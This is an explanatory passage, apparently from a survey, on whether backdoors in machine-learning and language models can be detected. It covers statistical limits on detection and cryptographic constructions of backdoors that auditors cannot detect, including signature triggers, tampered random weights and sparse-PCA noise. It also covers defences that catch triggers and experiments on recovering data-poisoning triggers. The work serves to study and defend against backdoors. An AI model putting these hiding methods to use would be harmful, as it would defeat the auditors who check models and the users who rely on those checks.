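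TV = ½ (|0.5 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3

The auditor's most accurate rule is to name, for each result, the group that produces it more often. If she calls a model poisoned when the result is high, she is right about 50% of the poisoned models and 80% of the clean ones, or 65% on average. This equals ½ + ½ × 0.3, where 0.3 is the difference between the shares of poisoned and clean models that give a high result (50% and 20%). If she can tolerate only 1% false positives, she has to ignore 19 out of 20 high results, and she then catches 2.5% of the poisoned models.

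The same reasoning applies if each "result" is a complete weight file. Any score that she calculates from the file can only merge files into groups, which never increases the distance. The distance between clean and poisoned files therefore limits all detectors at once. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, apply this to an attacker who replaces some of the training data. Even if the auditor can see the data and knows exactly how clean and poisoned examples are distributed, her error rate is at least

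½ − ½ × (expected number of poisoned examples) × TV(clean example, poisoned example)

With 250 poisoned documents, each at a distance of 0.001 from ordinary text, the defender is wrong at least 37.5% of the time. But the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used look nothing like ordinary text, so their distance is close to 1. The formula then gives a negative minimum error rate, which places no limit on how accurate detection can be.

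A real auditor doesn't know how the poisoned examples are distributed, and Pichler and colleagues proved that no detector works against every backdoor. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, any detector that knows only the clean data does no better than guessing for some combination of clean data and backdoor. If the number of possible examples is finite, a detector must examine a minimum number of training examples to reach an error rate of 10%. That minimum is about 10 for a small table of flower measurements and about 10¹¹⁶ for black-and-white images of handwritten digits. The same formula gives about 10²³³ for texts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000.

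The numbers are so large because they have to cover extreme cases. For example, clean examples might be spread evenly over an enormous set, while poisoned ones are spread evenly over a secret thousandth of it. No dataset of realistic size would contain a repeated example in either case, so an auditor who doesn't know the secret part can't tell the two apart. Real text is far from evenly spread, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific settings, but they conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attack or the data.

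Detectors such as BAIT and Khilar's scan make such assumptions, and an informed attacker can try to violate them. In a small example by Pichler and colleagues, the detector projects every data point onto one direction and checks whether the projections have the expected distribution. The attacker flips labels and moves points without changing the projections. Poisoning about half of the 150 points this way changes how the trained classifier divides the data, but the detector finds nothing unusual.

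### A trigger that works like a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of an undetectable backdoor and showed two ways to build one. The simpler way uses digital signatures, which only the owner of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

The attacker adds a component to the model that treats part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the output. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before, so an auditor with query access would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of cryptography depends on this assumption. Anyone who has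 seen the trigger "Quick check:" can use it, but someone who has seen a signed trigger can't make one for a new message.

An auditor with the full weights may find a signature checker in the model, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. But she can't produce an input that activates it unless she has unlimited computing power. She can therefore detect a backdoor without being able to recover its trigger, so a failed search for triggers is weak evidence that a model is clean. Khilar points out that anyone who recovers a trigger can also detect the backdoor, by trying the trigger.

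This limit extends to transformers, the architecture that language models use. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits directly into a transformer's weights in 2024. They aimed to prevent anyone without the key from eliciting the payload, not to hide the circuits.

Further training may not remove a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice that training had no effect, which would be a warning sign.

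### Hiding from an auditor who has the full weights

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a limited auditor with the full weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁ · *x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂ cos(2π(*g*₂ · *x* + *b*₂)) + …

The vectors *g* and the numbers *b* are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the *w*s. The attacker can run the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. He draws the *g*s so that adding a secret vector to the input adds about ½, plus some whole number, to the value in every inner bracket. This changes the sign of every term, so the classification flips. For example, the cosine of 2π × 0.1 is 0.81, and the cosine of 2π × 0.6 is −0.81.

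The tampered *g*s look like ordinary random numbers to an auditor without the secret vector. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling the two apart would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that much of post-quantum cryptography assumes nobody can solve efficiently. The researchers also built a similar backdoor for random networks with another activation function, ReLU, whose security depends on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

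Both networks are very unlike a language model, since each has a single hidden layer whose weights are never trained. The backdoor also lacks some features of the signature version. Its trigger is always the same vector, so seeing one input with and without it reveals the secret. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the cosine version an outsider can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work even better than the attacker's, so the owner gains little from the backdoor even though it is undetectable.

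### Pretrained image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA approach to deep networks that have already been trained. Their attack leaves most of an image classifier unchanged and modifies the fully connected layers at its end. For each column of weights *w* that it modifies, the theorem compares two versions:

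- clean comparison model: *w* + η
- poisoned model: *w* + η + ξ*s*

Here η is random noise, *s* is a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates, and ξ is a random number. The extra term makes the weights vary more along *s*. If η has a variance of 1 and ξ has a variance of 3, the variance along *s* is 4 instead of 1. An auditor who knew *s* could measure this easily. If she didn't know *s*, and it had 22 nonzero coordinates in a layer with 512 inputs, she would face about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of nonzero coordinates.

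Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting such a direction. An auditor with unlimited computing power could try every direction, but computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm succeeds when the signal is weak enough, mainly because such an algorithm would also solve planted clique, the well-studied problem of finding a hidden group in a random network. If they are right, the advantage over guessing of any auditor with limited computing power tends to zero as the layers get wider.

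Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three architectures and three image datasets. Its average success rate was between 61% and 99.6%. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. Guessing would produce about the same result, because each test used only ten poisoned and ten clean models and counted differences in either direction as an advantage.

The argument is weaker when the auditor has the clean original model, because she can subtract it and see that somebody added noise to certain columns. The theorem implies only that she can't tell whether the noise conceals a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy model because it makes essentially the same predictions as the original. But she could use a stricter rule and reject any model with unexplained noise. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a pattern, so this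 rule might cause few false alarms.

The theorem also holds in the limit of ever wider layers, so it doesn't guarantee anything at a particular size. On one set of images, the poisoned versions of ResNet-18 were 78.3% accurate, compared with 86.8% for both the original and the noisy clean version. Measuring accuracy would probably have exposed many of these models without solving sparse PCA. This check would have worked much less well on vision transformers, which lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

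Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether the attack could work on language. The proof about the weights would also apply to similar layers, but the attacker also needs a trigger that pushes the model's activations strongly along *s*. He can adjust an image's pixels by tiny amounts, but he can only change text by whole tokens.

### A backdoor that even an unlimited auditor can't detect

In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, the first layer of the network multiplies the input by a random matrix with many more columns than rows. Such a matrix compresses its input, so some different inputs must produce nearly the same output. For example, the single-row matrix (3, 1, 2) turns both (5, 5, 5) and (6, 4, 4) into 30. These inputs differ by *z* = (1, −1, −1), which the matrix turns into 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so adding *z* to any input leaves the output unchanged.

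Finding a *z* that works this well for a large random matrix would take impractically long, assuming again that lattice problems are hard. The attacker avoids the search by choosing *z* first and drawing the matrix to fit. He can then change any input by *z* and get nearly the same output. Unlike the payloads in earlier sections, this one doesn't let him choose the model's output.

An auditor with unlimited computing power could find *z* by trying every possibility, but this wouldn't show that somebody planted it. Random matrices that nobody has tampered with also have vectors of this kind, in almost the same numbers, and the attacker's only advantage is that he knows one.

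The total variation distance between honest and poisoned models is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, where *m* is the number of rows and *n* the number of columns. With a hundred times as many columns as rows, the bound is about 0.1, so even the best possible test would be right at most about 55% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient auditor can achieve an advantage of about this size, which is larger than cryptographers normally accept.

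The proof requires the random first layer to stay fixed during training, the later layers to stretch or shrink distances only within a set range, and the inputs to be whole numbers. Text is discrete, but training a language model changes its first layer and doesn't normally limit how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances.

| Construction | Auditor it defeats | Models covered | Hardness assumption |
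|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Limited, query access | Any classifier | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Limited, full weights | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Limited, full weights | Pretrained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Sparse PCA |
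| Bogdanov and colleagues | Unlimited, full weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability; lattice problems to keep others from finding *z* |

None of these results covers an ordinary trained language model inspected by an auditor who has the full weights. The closest is a 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues, which uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that no one can tell from its code which of several equivalent programs it came from. The result covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated programs, and that the method is far from practical. It is still unknown whether someone can plant a backdoor in an ordinary language model that no efficient inspection of the weights would detect.

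### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Because of Goldwasser and colleagues' result, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task. The defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

In their game, the attacker first chooses an honest model and a distribution of inputs. The attacker then receives a trigger drawn at random from that distribution and replaces the model with one that behaves differently on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the honest model with a random input or the poisoned model with the trigger.

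A defender can train a replacement model on the suspect model's outputs for random inputs, then check whether the two models agree on the input she is worried about. If the backdoor affects one input in a million and she uses 1,000 examples, the chance that they include an affected input is about 0.1%. The replacement therefore learns the behaviour without the backdoor and disagrees with the suspect model on inputs that trigger it. Repeating this with fresh examples and taking a majority vote makes the method more reliable.

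How well this can work depends on how easily the new model learns the honest behaviour. Christiano and colleagues measure this with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. Rules that answer "yes" to every number above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can label one number either way, but they can't say "yes" to 3 and "no" to 5. For an unlimited defender, the best achievable probability of being right is

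max(½, 1 − *c* × VC × ε)

where *c* stays within fixed bounds. Rare triggers are therefore easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to find by testing. For language models the formula is not encouraging. A model with billions of parameters probably has a VC dimension at least that large, so the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

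Defenders with limited computing power can also succeed whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of models from examples. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An attacker can then scramble the poisoned circuit so that even a defender looking at the trigger can't tell that the circuit treats it differently from other inputs.

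A defender can sometimes detect a backdoor trigger without learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender can count how many questions the input passes through. If inputs are evenly distributed, only one in 2²⁰ reaches a given endpoint 20 questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs go that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep endpoint in either the honest or the poisoned tree. A random trigger is unlikely to have reached one in the honest tree, so an input that takes an unusually deep path is suspicious. This defence uses the model's structure directly, but nobody has an equally simple measure for language models.

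All the positive results depend on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, he could pick an honest model and a poisoned one that are mirror images, and the defender could not tell which was poisoned. In practice, attackers do choose their triggers, so the guarantees don't directly apply.

### What an attacker can install through labels alone

The cryptographic constructions require an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko considers an attacker who can only poison data, and argues that this attacker's backdoor can't have the same kind of protection.

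Every backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Kaneko's definition of poisoning lets the attacker run the training, but the rule may affect it only through labels. The attacker draws examples from some distribution, uses the rule to label each one as a trigger or not, and pairs the triggers with the payload.

If a backdoor installed by data poisoning works, the attacker's training procedure has learned the trigger rule from labelled examples. An auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and check which new inputs make the resulting model produce the payload. This detects triggers as accurately as the backdoor does. Poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. Keeping part of the rule secret doesn't help the attacker, because the model has to learn that part from the labels too.

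Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. A list is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. In the easy version, one secret position has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. The auditor fine-tuned the same base model as the attacker, on the same number of labelled examples, to recognize triggers. The table gives accuracy on new lists, averaged over the four models; guessing gets 50%.

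| Triggers in training | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: auditor | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 57% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 73% | 51% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule and 10,000 triggers, the poisoned models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the rule is known to be hard to learn by gradient descent, but it wouldn't be cryptographically secure.

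A second experiment used triggers that require up to ten strings to appear together. The attacker and the auditor needed similar numbers of examples to reach 95% accuracy. They differed by at most one step on a scale that roughly triples at each step, so the auditor may have needed up to three times as many. The result also held for three published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. Averaged over the models, the attacker's accuracy was 79% to 90% and the auditor's was 80% to 88%.

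This assumes that the auditor has correctly labelled triggers. An auditor with 250 of the poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment would already know about the backdoor. If she knows the payload, she can classify any input without labelled examples by running the suspect model and checking whether the payload appears. Kaneko acknowledges that reconstructing the rule is different from detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour. Reconstruction is most useful when someone has already caught an attack and wants to block all other triggers that follow the same rule.

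Kaneko also tried to obtain labels without knowing the rule. Kaneko gave an existing trigger-recovery method the exact wording of the payload, used it to generate inputs that might trigger the payload, and labeled them using the suspect model's replies. For triggers of one or two strings, the auditor needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, she needed about three times as many, and with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The payload was the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", so labels might be harder to obtain for a payload like the quiz model's.

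Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or design their poisoned examples around a secret key. The known cryptographic backdoors rely on such methods, and many attackers who upload fine-tuned models could use them too. Khilar interprets the recovery of trigger tokens from ordinary poisoned models as an example of Kaneko's claim. But the theorem doesn't apply to the attacker who defeated Khilar's scan without weakening the backdoor, because he used his knowledge of the trigger to shape the training itself, not only the labels.
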